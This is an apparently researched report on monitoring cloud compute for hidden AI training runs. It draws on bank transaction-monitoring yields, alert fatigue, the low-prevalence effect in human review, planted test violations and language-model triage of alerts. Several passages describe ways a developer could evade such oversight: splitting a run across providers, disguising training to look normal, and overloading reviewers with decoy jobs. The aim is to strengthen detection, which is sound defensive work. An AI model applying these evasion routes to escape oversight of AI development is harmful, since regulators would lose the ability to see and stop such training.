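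An alert may be correct when it is raised but seem mistaken after the customer files a late declaration. If a customer starts training on Monday and declares it on Thursday, Monday's alert correctly reported undeclared work. Counting it as a false positive would understate the detector's accuracy, while counting it as a caught violation would overstate how well the detector finds hidden training. It is best to record late declarations separately, which also shows how many alerts result from late paperwork.

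Most late declarations are probably oversights, but if a provider closed every case as soon as a declaration arrived, violators could train in secret and declare a run only if a reviewer wrote to them. The reviewer should therefore check whether the customer filed the declaration before learning of the alert, and whether it matches what the chips had been doing. A customer who declares several runs only after receiving a reviewer's letter needs a closer look.

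## What bank transaction monitoring shows about yield

Banks have about thirty years' experience with alerts that are mostly innocent. Most countries require them to look for signs of money laundering and to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) about any customer they suspect. US banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects them. In Britain, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, most of them from banks.

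Nobody knows how many of these reports concern real crimes, so banks and their critics argue about yield, the share of alerts or reports that lead to a specified later step, such as an investigation. A compute provider would soon have its own yields and could easily misread them.

### How a payment becomes a report

Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, describes the usual process, drawing on 63 interviews with bank staff, regulators, police and others:

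1. The bank's payment systems send transactions to monitoring software, usually in daily, weekly or monthly batches.
2. The software applies rules, such as one that looks for sudden activity in a dormant account. Some software also compares customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers. A match raises an alert.
3. A first reviewer closes the obvious false alarms.
4. A second reviewer examines the remaining alerts as cases and may ask the customer or another bank for information.
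5. A more experienced investigator takes the cases that still look suspicious and recommends whether to file a SAR. Some cases lead to a fresh check of the customer's background instead.
6. The bank sends the SAR to the country's financial intelligence unit, the office that stores these reports and passes them on. In the United States this is FinCEN.
7. A police or tax investigator may receive the SAR directly or find it later by searching for a name.

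Most of the work is closing alerts. In a survey of mainly European banks by the consulting firm EY (2018), 67% of investigators did first reviews and 22% did more detailed investigations.

The process is also slow. If a bank checks its payments monthly and then takes the 30 days that US rules allow to file a report, two months can pass before the authorities hear about a payment. In that time, a developer could complete two-thirds of a 90-day training run.

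### Yields at each step

The reporting yield is the share of alerts that lead to a SAR, and the follow-up yield is the share of SARs that investigators pursue. Multiplying the two gives the overall yield, the share of alerts that investigators pursue.

Redhead reports that reviewers dismiss 70% to 95% of alerts as false positives, that 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, and that less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to investigators. The 2% to 10% range comes mostly from the interviews, although two interviewees had seen yields of 20% to 30%. For the share of reports that are of immediate use, he cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the European Union's police agency, and his own earlier study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. He describes most such figures as anecdotal guesses, because agencies do not usually trace what happens to a report.

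The largest count of alerts comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The institute is the banks' trade association and considers the reporting rules outdated, so it has an interest in showing low yields.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Yield |
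|---|---|---|
| EY, mainly European banks | Alerts that led to a SAR | Retail 14%, corporate 6%, wealth management 1%, markets 0.2% |
| Bank Policy Institute, 19 US banks | SARs filed per alert reviewed | 4% |
| Redhead, interviews | Alerts that led to a report | 2–10% |
| Redhead, interviews | Staff referrals that led to a report | 50–60% |
| Bank Policy Institute, banks that keep records | SARs that drew a law enforcement inquiry | Median 4% |
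| Europol, cited by Redhead | Reports likely to be of immediate value | 10% |
| RUSI interviews, cited by Redhead | Reports of immediate use | 1–2% |

Yield varies greatly by type of business. EY found that monitoring systems in banks' markets divisions, which trade securities, commonly went a full year without an alert that led to a SAR. An average over the whole bank would hide this, just as an average false positive rate can hide the effect of batch inference on a few cloud customers.

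Referrals from staff have a much higher yield than software alerts. A cashier or account manager usually considers innocent explanations before raising a concern, and several officials told Redhead that the resulting reports contained more useful detail. But staff see only a small part of what customers do, so they do not necessarily find a larger share of launderers than the software does.

### The origin of "95%"

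Articles about bank monitoring often say that 95% of alerts are false, but the number has no clear primary source. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives the average as 90% to 95%. Redhead's range of 70% to 95% draws on publications by the consulting firms PwC (2010), EY (2018), Bain (2018) and McKinsey (2020). EY's survey seems to have had only 19 respondents, judging by its percentages, and it does not report a 95% figure.

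A false-positive rate of about 96% is plausible for large US banks if "false" means only that the bank filed no suspicious activity report (SAR). In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the number of SARs was 4% of the number of alerts.

EY's results show how much the false positive rate depends on its definition. In corporate banking, reviewers closed 69% of alerts at the first review. Another 15% came from errors in the data, and 10% deserved investigation but did not lead to a suspicious activity report. The same bank could therefore report a false positive rate of 69%, 84% or 94%. It could also eliminate the 15% by correcting its data, without changing any detection rules.

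### From 16 million alerts to 25,600 inquiries

The Bank Policy Institute's figures allow a rough calculation of the overall yield. Among banks that record inquiries from law enforcement, the median bank received one about 4% of its SARs. If that share held for all 19 banks:

- 16,000,000 alerts led to 640,000 SARs, or 1 for every 25 alerts.
- 640,000 SARs led to 25,600 inquiries, or 1 for every 25 SARs.
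- The overall yield was 0.16%, or 1 inquiry for every 625 alerts.

The banks spent about $2.4 billion complying with these rules, or about $94,000 per inquiry. Part of that money paid for other work, including 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions.

The estimate of 25,600 could be wrong in several ways. A median gives small and huge banks equal weight, and banks that record inquiries may differ from those that don't. Some SARs began with a staff referral instead of an alert, and one SAR can cover several alerts. Inquiries are also an imperfect measure of use, because an investigator can use a SAR without contacting the bank, or contact the bank and learn nothing. Redhead's ranges imply a fifty-fold spread in overall yield, from 0.02% (2% of alerts reported and 1% of reports used) to 1% (10% of each).

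The same banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of an inquiry.

### Why a yield is not an error rate

Banks use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss, not the share of innocent units that raise an alert. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers raise one alert each and reviewers dismiss 9,500. The bank would call this a false positive rate of 95%. But if nearly all its customers are innocent, only about 1% of innocent customers raised an alert. The bank's 95% therefore can't be compared with the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured for hidden training.

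The yield is unreliable even as an estimate of precision. A SAR records a suspicion, and a bank may file one mainly to protect itself from a fine. A closed alert means only that a reviewer found an acceptable explanation. Suppose reviewers file reports on 40 of 1,000 alerts and close the other 960. If all 40 reports are right and every closed alert is innocent, precision is 4%, the same as the yield. But the bank's records would look the same if only 10 of the reports were right and 48 of the closed alerts (5%) concerned launderers. Precision would then be 5.8%, and the reviewers would have dismissed 48 of the 58 launderers the software found.

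The detection rate is even harder to estimate, because banks rarely investigate customers who raised no alert. To look for missed cases, a bank may lower a rule's threshold and review the additional alerts. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, considers this a weak test and notes that the change is usually small, such as 10%. The test can find launderers whose payments fell just below the threshold, but not those whose payments look nothing like what the rule describes.

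Fraud is easier to measure than money laundering because the victim usually complains. A European specialist told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card", so a bank may never learn that it closed the wrong alert. The police could tell the bank what became of its reports, but they often don't know themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that US agencies largely do not collect data on how they use banks' reports or how the reports affect cases. GAO's 2019 *Bank Secrecy Act* report found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured how many of the banks' reports produced investigations, but did not consistently share the results.

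Random checks can find what targeted ones miss. The British Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) reports that some supervisors randomly selected 681 firms they had rated medium or low risk and found 142 (21%) breaking money-laundering rules. In ordinary reviews that year, 27% of firms were breaking the rules. Supervisors choose firms in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but the risk ratings do not seem to have separated compliant firms from non-compliant ones very well. These checks covered firms' procedures, so a bank would need a similar random sample of customers to learn how much laundering its software misses.

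### Models that learn from past reports

A bank can train a machine-learning model to predict which alerts will lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), then use it to rank new alerts or close the least promising ones. Since nobody knows which customers were laundering money, the model learns from reviewers' past decisions, including any consistent mistakes they made.

Suppose a bank has 5,000 old alerts about cash deposits and 5,000 about transfers between companies, and 5% of each group really involved laundering. Reviewers found cash suspicious and company transfers hard to understand, so they reported 20% of the cash alerts and only 2% of the transfer alerts. A model trained on these decisions would rank cash alerts well above transfer alerts. If the bank used the model to close the lower half of the ranking automatically, it would keep roughly the 5,000 cash alerts and close the transfer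 alerts.

The model would look excellent when judged against past reports, because the bank would still review 1,000 of the 1,100 alerts that had led to a SAR, or 91%. But it would review only 250 of the 500 alerts that involved laundering. This would get worse with time because reviewers would no longer see company transfers, so the next set of training data would contain no reports about them, and the next model would rank them even lower.

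The Wolfsberg Group recommends adding cases from other sources, such as staff referrals and court orders from criminal investigations, so the model can learn risks the old rules missed. It also criticises the expectation that a new system must catch everything the old one reported, which it calls "No SAR/STR left behind". In the example, this rule would stop the bank from closing the 100 company transfers that reviewers had reported, but it would also make the bank repeat every mistaken report.

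Controlled evidence that machine learning improves detection is hard to find. Redhead cites a 2018 industry survey in which 34% of financial institutions were already using new analytical techniques against money laundering. He describes the early evidence on banks' reforms as broadly positive, but limited and anecdotal. A fair trial would run the old rules and the new model on the same customers. Reviewers would judge the alerts without knowing which system raised them, and would also investigate a random sample of customers whom neither system flagged. The Wolfsberg Group wants regulators to stop expecting banks to run both systems in parallel when they switch. That would save money, but banks would lose their best chance to make this comparison.

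### Are stored reports worth keeping?

Defenders of high-volume reporting object that immediate use is the wrong measure. An investigator may search for a suspect years after a bank filed a report, and weak reports from several banks can together reveal a crime that no single bank could see. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year. It also describes 37 prosecutions that agencies nominated for an award. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in these cases, an average of 437 each, and the cases led to 96 convictions. These were some of the most successful cases, but they show how a report can be useful even if it would never justify an investigation by itself.

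The criminal investigation branch of the US tax authority makes a similar case, saying that it searched the reports in 94% of its cases in 2025 (IRS, 2026). FinCEN adds that 88.6% of the cases it opened that year had at least one report about the main suspect. In Britain, the Home Office found that SARs helped deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36% of all assets denied to them.

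The main reply is that most of these reports helped only after investigators already had a suspect. Only 11.7% of the tax investigations began with a report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that if the information is useful mainly at that stage, investigators should get a warrant for it, and banks should not have to report millions of customers in advance. (The 275 in the title is an estimate and appears to count only investigations that began with a SAR. With cash reports included, the same method gives about 308.)

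The existence of a report about a suspect also doesn't show that the report helped. Two-thirds of the tax suspects had a report of a large cash transaction. Banks must file these on any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, including many honest shopkeepers. Without knowing how often similar people who were not under investigation had reports, we can't tell how much of the 88.6% is coincidence.

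The best long-term figures are for these cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened 5.7% of them through FinCEN's portal within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports from 2014, the share after nine years was 7.6%. Later use therefore raised the total by only about a third between the third year and the ninth. The share for SARs may well be higher, since a cash report requires no suspicion.

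Whether a report was opened is also a poor measure of its value. Users can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read the main details in a list of search results without opening the report. Some agencies keep copies on their own systems, which these figures leave out. When GAO included those copies, it found that agencies had opened 52% of the reports naming more than 50 people in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports. Such reports match more searches simply because they contain more names, and some officials complained that they were hard to interpret.

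Warrants would not completely replace stored reports, because an investigator has to know which bank to ask. In the United States, however, an agency can use FinCEN to send the name of someone it reasonably suspects of money laundering or terrorism to almost 14,000 financial institutions, which check whether they have dealt with that person. In 2025, agencies sent the names of 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive answers, about nine per person. In GAO's survey, 66% of agencies said they could have used this system in place of cash reports, but only 25% said it would have been about as efficient.

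A system like this could replace much of the routine reporting in compute monitoring. A regulator that suspected a developer could ask every provider for its billing records on that developer, without collecting reports on thousands of innocent customers. Providers would have to keep the records long enough, and the regulator would need some other reason to suspect the developer. Speed matters more than in most financial cases, because a record found two years later may support a fine but would be too late to stop the training run.

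### Problems that compute monitoring would share

Hidden training resembles money laundering more than fraud, because no victim reports it. Theft of computing time is more like fraud, since account holders notice unexpected bills. A provider will therefore collect confirmed cases of theft much faster than confirmed cases of hidden training. If it trains one detection model on both, the model may become good at detecting theft but remain poor at detecting hidden training. The provider's overall yield would then rise even though it was catching few more of the violations that most concern a regulator.

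Feedback would be easier to arrange at the start than to add later. The US reporting law dates from 1970, but the tax investigators took until March 2025 to announce a programme to tell banks which reports were useful. A compute regulator could require a reference number on every report and require investigators to record whether the report started a case, supported an existing one or proved irrelevant. It could also give reviewers the results of closed cases, so that they could learn from those as well as from one another's decisions.

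A fixed threshold gives customers a reason to split transactions to stay below it, which is called structuring. At the US banks that sorted alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned customers who seemed to be doing this. GAO reports that financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. Law enforcement officials see this partly as a benefit, since criminals who avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold do things that attract attention. Avoiding a compute threshold could also attract attention, but only if somebody compares records from different providers.

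A fixed threshold also catches more innocent people over time. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972, when it was worth about $73,000 in 2023 money. Adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. SARs depend less on the amount. According to GAO, doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have reduced cash reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. A threshold of 10^26 operations will similarly cover more ordinary developers as chips get faster and cheaper, unless the regulator raises it. Raising a threshold has a drawback too, since 76% of the law enforcement agencies in GAO's survey expected a higher cash threshold to harm their work.

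### Where compute differs from banking

Compute monitoring could cover far fewer units than bank monitoring does. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which could never investigate 4.8 million SARs individually. By the earlier estimate, random errors at 500 large computing facilities would cause about 180 false alerts a year. A regulator could investigate each alert until it knew the cause, and inspect a few facilities at random. Within a few years it would have a set of alerts with known causes, which banks have never had.

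A large training run is also harder to divide than cash. A criminal with $63,000 can make seven deposits of $9,000, and each will look like a shop's weekly takings. If a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations were split equally among ten providers, each would still be supplying about 4,000 to 6,000 H100s, enough to notice a large customer. Smaller runs would be much easier to hide by splitting them.

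Compute monitoring can use physical evidence that banks don't have. Whether a payment is laundering depends on where the money came from, and a transfer of drug profits can look exactly like a transfer of wages. Training, by contrast, leaves traces in a chip's power use and memory traffic whatever the customer says about it. A provider can also run disguised training on its own chips to measure how often its detector catches that disguise. A bank can test its software with invented payments, but it can't be sure that they resemble what launderers do.

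These advantages apply mainly to undeclared frontier training. The US rule of November 2026 covers much smaller clusters, and therefore many more data centres and customers. When a barred company rents chips through a shell company, a power meter cannot show who really owns the shell. The provider has to rely on company registers, payment records and the customer's own answers, as a bank does, and should expect similar difficulty finding out which alerts were right.

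## Alert fatigue and the limits of review

Banks and security teams can live with mostly innocent alerts only while somebody examines each one properly. "Alert fatigue" is the usual name for what happens when reviewers start to skip, delay or misjudge them. The term covers at least four problems with different causes:

- **Overload:** more alerts arrive than the reviewers have hours to examine.
- **The cry-wolf effect:** after many false alerts, reviewers learn to distrust new ones and stop taking them seriously.
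- **The low-prevalence effect:** people miss rare things because they are rare, even when they are searching in earnest.
- **Burnout:** the work exhausts people, who lose interest or resign.

More staff would relieve overload, but they would not help a reviewer who looks straight at a real violation and fails to recognise it.

### How many alerts a team can review

Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a day and each takes 20 minutes to review. The reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Staffing those shifts every day of the year requires about 70 people working 220 days each.

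In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), security analysts had about five minutes a case, and most found that too short. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, four analysts who explained their thinking aloud took a median of ten minutes. At ten minutes an alert, 1,000 alerts would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts, and at five minutes about 10.

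When more alerts arrive each day than reviewers can clear, the backlog grows by the difference every day until the shortfall ends. If 40 reviewers come to work instead of 42, and each alert takes 20 minutes, they clear 960 of the day's 1,000 alerts and leave 40. After a year at that staffing, the backlog is 14,600 alerts, and a team that works through them in order takes 15 days to reach a new one.

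A team with barely enough capacity also falls behind, because alerts arrive in bunches and reviewers can't use quiet hours to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet. In a simple model of a queue, one reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average of 20 minutes. The average time from arrival to decision is 20 / (1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of working time that reviews fill. That is 40 minutes when reviews fill half the reviewer's time, 200 minutes at 90% and 2,000 minutes, or more than four working days, at 99%. A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as u approaches 100%.

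An overloaded review team has to shorten its reviews, close old alerts unread or ignore whole categories of alerts, and any of these lowers the share of violations it finds. The detector's published detection rate would stay the same, because it is based on alerts raised, not alerts examined. A developer could also overload the team on purpose by running harmless jobs that look like training.

Compute monitoring could produce too many alerts to review or few enough for one person, depending on the method. Rahman and Tajdari's detector would raise about 31,600 alerts on a million workloads if 1 in 1,000 hid training, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each would fill about 1,300 shifts. The combined power test on 500 facilities would raise about one random false alert every two days. A single reviewer could handle that, though they might go years without seeing a real violation.

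### Learned distrust

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave laboratory volunteers a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of the volunteers answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, so their responses fell in proportion to the alarms' reliability. Most of the others answered either every alarm or none.

The detector's precision is 3.1%, so a reviewer who behaved this way would take about 1 alert in 32 seriously. If the reviewer chose those alerts at random, they would follow up about 31 of the 989 violations the detector caught. Real reviewers should do better, because they can look at the evidence behind an alert before deciding how much attention to give it. The volunteers were also busy with another task, whereas a reviewer's job is to read alerts.

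Working teams show some sign of the same distrust. When Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed security staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, one analyst argued that nobody should fully trust automation because of false positives. But this opinion doesn't show how often the analyst ignored the tools.

### Why people miss rare things

The low-prevalence effect has much better evidence. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures of cluttered objects, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

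Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults at Duke University, who searched for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten worked under the original conditions and missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one, and 31% when 2% did. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. With only ten people in a group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, so this is weak evidence that the effect of rarity disappears when people can correct their answers.

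They also doubted that the effect would affect radiologists, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and their volunteers spent less than three. A later hospital test suggests otherwise. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. The miss rates were 30% in normal work and 12% in the session, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Some of that gap may exist because people tend to be careful when they know they are in a study.

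Many other laboratories have since replicated the basic result. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They estimated separately how well searchers distinguish targets from other objects and how much evidence searchers demand before saying "present". When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its existence, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

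People may also adjust to the rarity of each kind of target separately. In a mobile game about airport screening, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly sees stolen accounts mining cryptocurrency could still be poor at recognising hidden training.

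These studies all involve searching pictures, but a simulation of office work comes closer to reviewing alerts. Participants processed 300 emails containing personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This suggests that when automatic filters remove most attacks, people become worse at catching the rest. However, this is a single experiment, while the evidence on pictures comes from 29 publications.

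For a reviewer of compute alerts, prevalence is the share of alerts that are real violations, which is the alerts' precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be 3.1%, within the range that most of the laboratory studies used. If reviewers missed 30% of the violations that the detector caught, they would find 692 of the 989, and the whole system would detect 69% of violations instead of 98.9%. The 30% comes from studies of people glancing at pictures, while reviewing an alert takes minutes and involves written records, so the true figure could be quite different. But a detection rate published for the detector alone surely overstates the whole system's.

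### Burnout and turnover

The evidence on burnout is mostly anecdotal. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that burnout was a problem on the team, and described recommending time off to people who had worked six or seven weeks straight. Another mentioned analysts who lost motivation because the tasks and tools never changed. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, add that junior analysts often leave and even less experienced people replace them.

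Turnover makes overload worse. If a third of a team leaves each year and each replacement works at half speed for six months, the team loses about 8% of its capacity. A team that previously had 5% more capacity than its alerts required would start to fall behind.

### What working analysts get right

Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre in April 2025. They chose six cases from the centre's records, covering 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had half an hour, their usual tools and no AI. For each case they had to say whether the alarm was true or false and explain why.

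They were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but they also gave the correct reason in only 22 of those 60. In 35, their reason was wrong or too vague to be useful, and in three they gave no reason.

The 83% is less impressive given that four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 decisions and misjudged or skipped the other five. A third of the cases were real, a far higher share than in most alert queues, so the low-prevalence effect should have had little influence. The answer key is also open to doubt, because Moosmann and colleagues scored one case as a false alarm but called it a true alarm in a footnote, on the grounds that the machine should never have produced such traffic.

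The quality of the analysts' reasons varied widely between cases. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight could explain it, because the centre's list of machines identified the scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed some traffic from software developers, but only one knew that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some of the others admitted that the traffic had felt normal to them.

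This is the most worrying result for compute monitoring. A reviewer who closes an alert because the job feels normal will be right nearly every time, because almost all alerts are innocent. But the same reviewer would also close an alert about hidden training designed to look normal. A manager could detect this weakness only by reading the reviewer's written reasons, not by counting correct decisions.

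Even an analyst with more than ten years in information technology gave some of the weakest explanations. The only analyst to finish early, in 18 minutes, was very confident but among the three lowest scorers. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have understood the alerts but written poorly. With only twelve people from one centre, the study can't establish how common the problem is.

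### Why some teams say false positives are not a problem

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. (The paper's introduction says nobody considered them a major issue, but its table shows that one analyst and two managers did.) The most common complaint, raised by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that teams could not see all the devices on their networks. Five people complained of being flooded with data from outside feeds of threat information, which one manager said had grown from 17 to 20 terabytes in two months.

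This seems to contradict both the title of *99% False Positives* and the common belief among researchers that false alarms ruin detectors. Part of the explanation is that everyone in these interviews corrected false positives by hand, rewriting a rule whenever it misfired. A team that can do this will keep cutting alerts until it can cope, then truthfully report that it is coping, but it will also miss more attacks. One manager said they could remove every false positive but would then miss some real attacks.

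The interviews also collected opinions, whereas Moosmann and colleagues measured decisions, and the two sets of results are compatible. The analysts in the Moosmann study correctly dismissed 85% of the false alarms, many of them quickly, so they too might say that false alarms were no great burden. The weakness was in their reasons, which an interview about workload would not reveal. The choice of participants may also have mattered, because Kokulu and colleagues found most of them through personal contacts, and managers who put forward analysts chose which ones.

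These interviews may be less reassuring for a compute provider. A company's security team defends its own network and may decide for itself which risks to accept. Reviewers with a legal duty to report violations might not be free to switch off a troublesome alert rule, and the customers who triggered it would have good reason to ask them to.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a known violation inserted to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have run such tests for years with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener, right after they respond, that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require such systems,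 but warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful.

Airports use these tests mainly to train and assess people. It is less clear whether the tests also help screeners find real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using undergraduates searching for letters. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the Ts in the original 250. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

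The benefit did not extend to targets that the tests left out. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. A provider that planted only ordinary training runs would probably not make its reviewers better at noticing disguised ones. It would need to plant every kind of violation it cares about, including old disguises that reviewers may have forgotten.

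Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. The difference matters because a reviewer's false alarm leads an official to ask questions about an innocent customer.

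Planted tests would measure reviewers' attention even if they did not improve it. By the rule of three, a team that catches all of 60 independent planted violations has a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Adding 50 planted alerts to 1,000 ordinary ones would also raise the share of violations in the queue from about 3% to nearly 8%, and reviewing them would take about two extra shifts. Each planted case would need a believable customer, bill and declaration, or reviewers would learn to spot the tests instead of the violations. Somebody outside the review team would have to keep a list of the planted cases so that none was reported to the regulator as real.

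A provider can test its reviewers alone by inserting a fabricated violation alert into their queue. To test the detector as well, it can run disguised training on its own chips under an ordinary-looking account. This second test is slower but much closer to what a violator would meet.

### Breaks, second looks and explanations

Rotating reviewers between tasks is a common suggestion, and the case for it is plausible but indirect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) had 60 people from the general public search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If so, breaks and changes of task should help. But Becker and colleagues list several other sensible remedies that failed to remove the effect of low prevalence, including forcing people to wait before answering and recording them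 on video. Rotation also has a drawback in compute monitoring, because a reviewer who knows a facility's habits can explain its alerts faster than a newcomer.

Fleck and Mitroff's correction key suggests letting reviewers reopen a case they have just closed. Billing records can still be checked hours later, unlike a bag that has left the airport with its owner. Reopening cases would take less staff time than having a second person review every alert, which would double the 42 shifts to 84. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for second review in experiments on rare targets.

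The timing of feedback to reviewers may matter too. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned the answer after every decision, probably because nearly all the answers confirmed that nothing was there. Summaries after a block of decisions had no clear effect, though all the data on summaries came from one publication. A provider should still tell its reviewers how their cases turned out, which banks have mostly failed to do, but it might do better to send the results in batches and emphasize the violations that reviewers missed.

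An experiment with working analysts supports investigating alerts in a fixed order. Kersten and colleagues worked with senior staff at a commercial security operations center (SOC) to design a four-stage process. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant to the customer, looks for related alerts, studies what the affected machine normally does, and then searches for evidence that an attack succeeded. Ten junior analysts each judged 80 alerts from a set of 200, and those who used the process were 2.5 times as likely to be right as those who didn't. One of the SOC's own analysts decided which answers were correct, so the process may partly have taught the junior analysts to agree with their seniors.

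Explanations attached to alerts could help for a similar reason. Many of the analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied complained of missing information that they had failed to find in time in the logs or the list of machines. Putting it in the alert would save them the search. It would not guarantee that they understood the alert, because some analysts who had to explain an alarm copied its name or the text the software had supplied. A reviewer should therefore have to cite at least one fact that was not in the alert, such as the customer's total chip-hours.

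### Review by language models

A language model can read an alert in seconds and does not get bored, so it could largely end overload. Human analysts are wary of using AI. Of the 12 whom Moosmann and colleagues tested, five said they used it but felt unsafe doing so, and the other seven did not use it. For a provider, it matters most whether a larger share of the alerts the model passes on would be correct, which depends on what the model is given to read.

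If a detector already makes the best possible use of a chip's telemetry, a language model reading the same telemetry can raise precision only by dropping the weaker alerts. Raising the detector's threshold would work equally well and lose the same number of real violations. If the detector is poor, the model may improve on it, but only as far as the information in the telemetry allows.

If the model also has the billing records, it can use job size to close false alerts. In the example with 31,600 alerts, suppose 90% of the false ones concern jobs too small to be part of a reportable run, while all 989 violations are large. Closing the alerts on small jobs leaves 3,057 false alerts and raises precision from 3.1% to 24% without losing any violations. A simple rule could do the same, but a language model is more useful when the extra information is in prose, such as a declaration, a company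 register or a letter from the customer's engineers. Some of that prose comes from the suspect, so the model should check it against records that the provider produced.

Field results fit this account. Microsoft's Security Copilot reached 80.1% precision when it started from incidents already under investigation. Nobody has published its precision without that context, so the result does not show how much the context contributed.

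A model that closes alerts can close real violations. Freitas and colleagues' model, which graded security incidents, dismissed 19% of the real attacks. At that rate, a model would close about 190 of the 989 violations. If it also closed 90% of the false alerts, a random sample of 300 closed alerts would contain about two violations, enough to warn the provider. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be only about two violations among some 27,500 closed alerts, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss both. The provider could still measure the model's miss rate by planting test violations, because it decides how many to plant.

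## Choosing a threshold and confirming alerts in stages

A provider with too many alerts can raise the detector's threshold, or keep it low and use other evidence to remove most of the false alerts. Raising the threshold is simpler, but it usually misses more violations.

### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. At the bottom left of the curve, the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alert, and at the top right it is so low that everything does.

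Rahman and Tajdari's rates of 98.9% and 3.06% are a single point on such a curve. To sketch the rest, suppose innocent scores follow a bell curve and violators' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 4.16 standard deviations, which reproduces those two rates. With a million workloads a day, 10 of them violations, the results would be:

| False positive rate | Detection rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
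|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 98.9% | 30,600 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1% | 97% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
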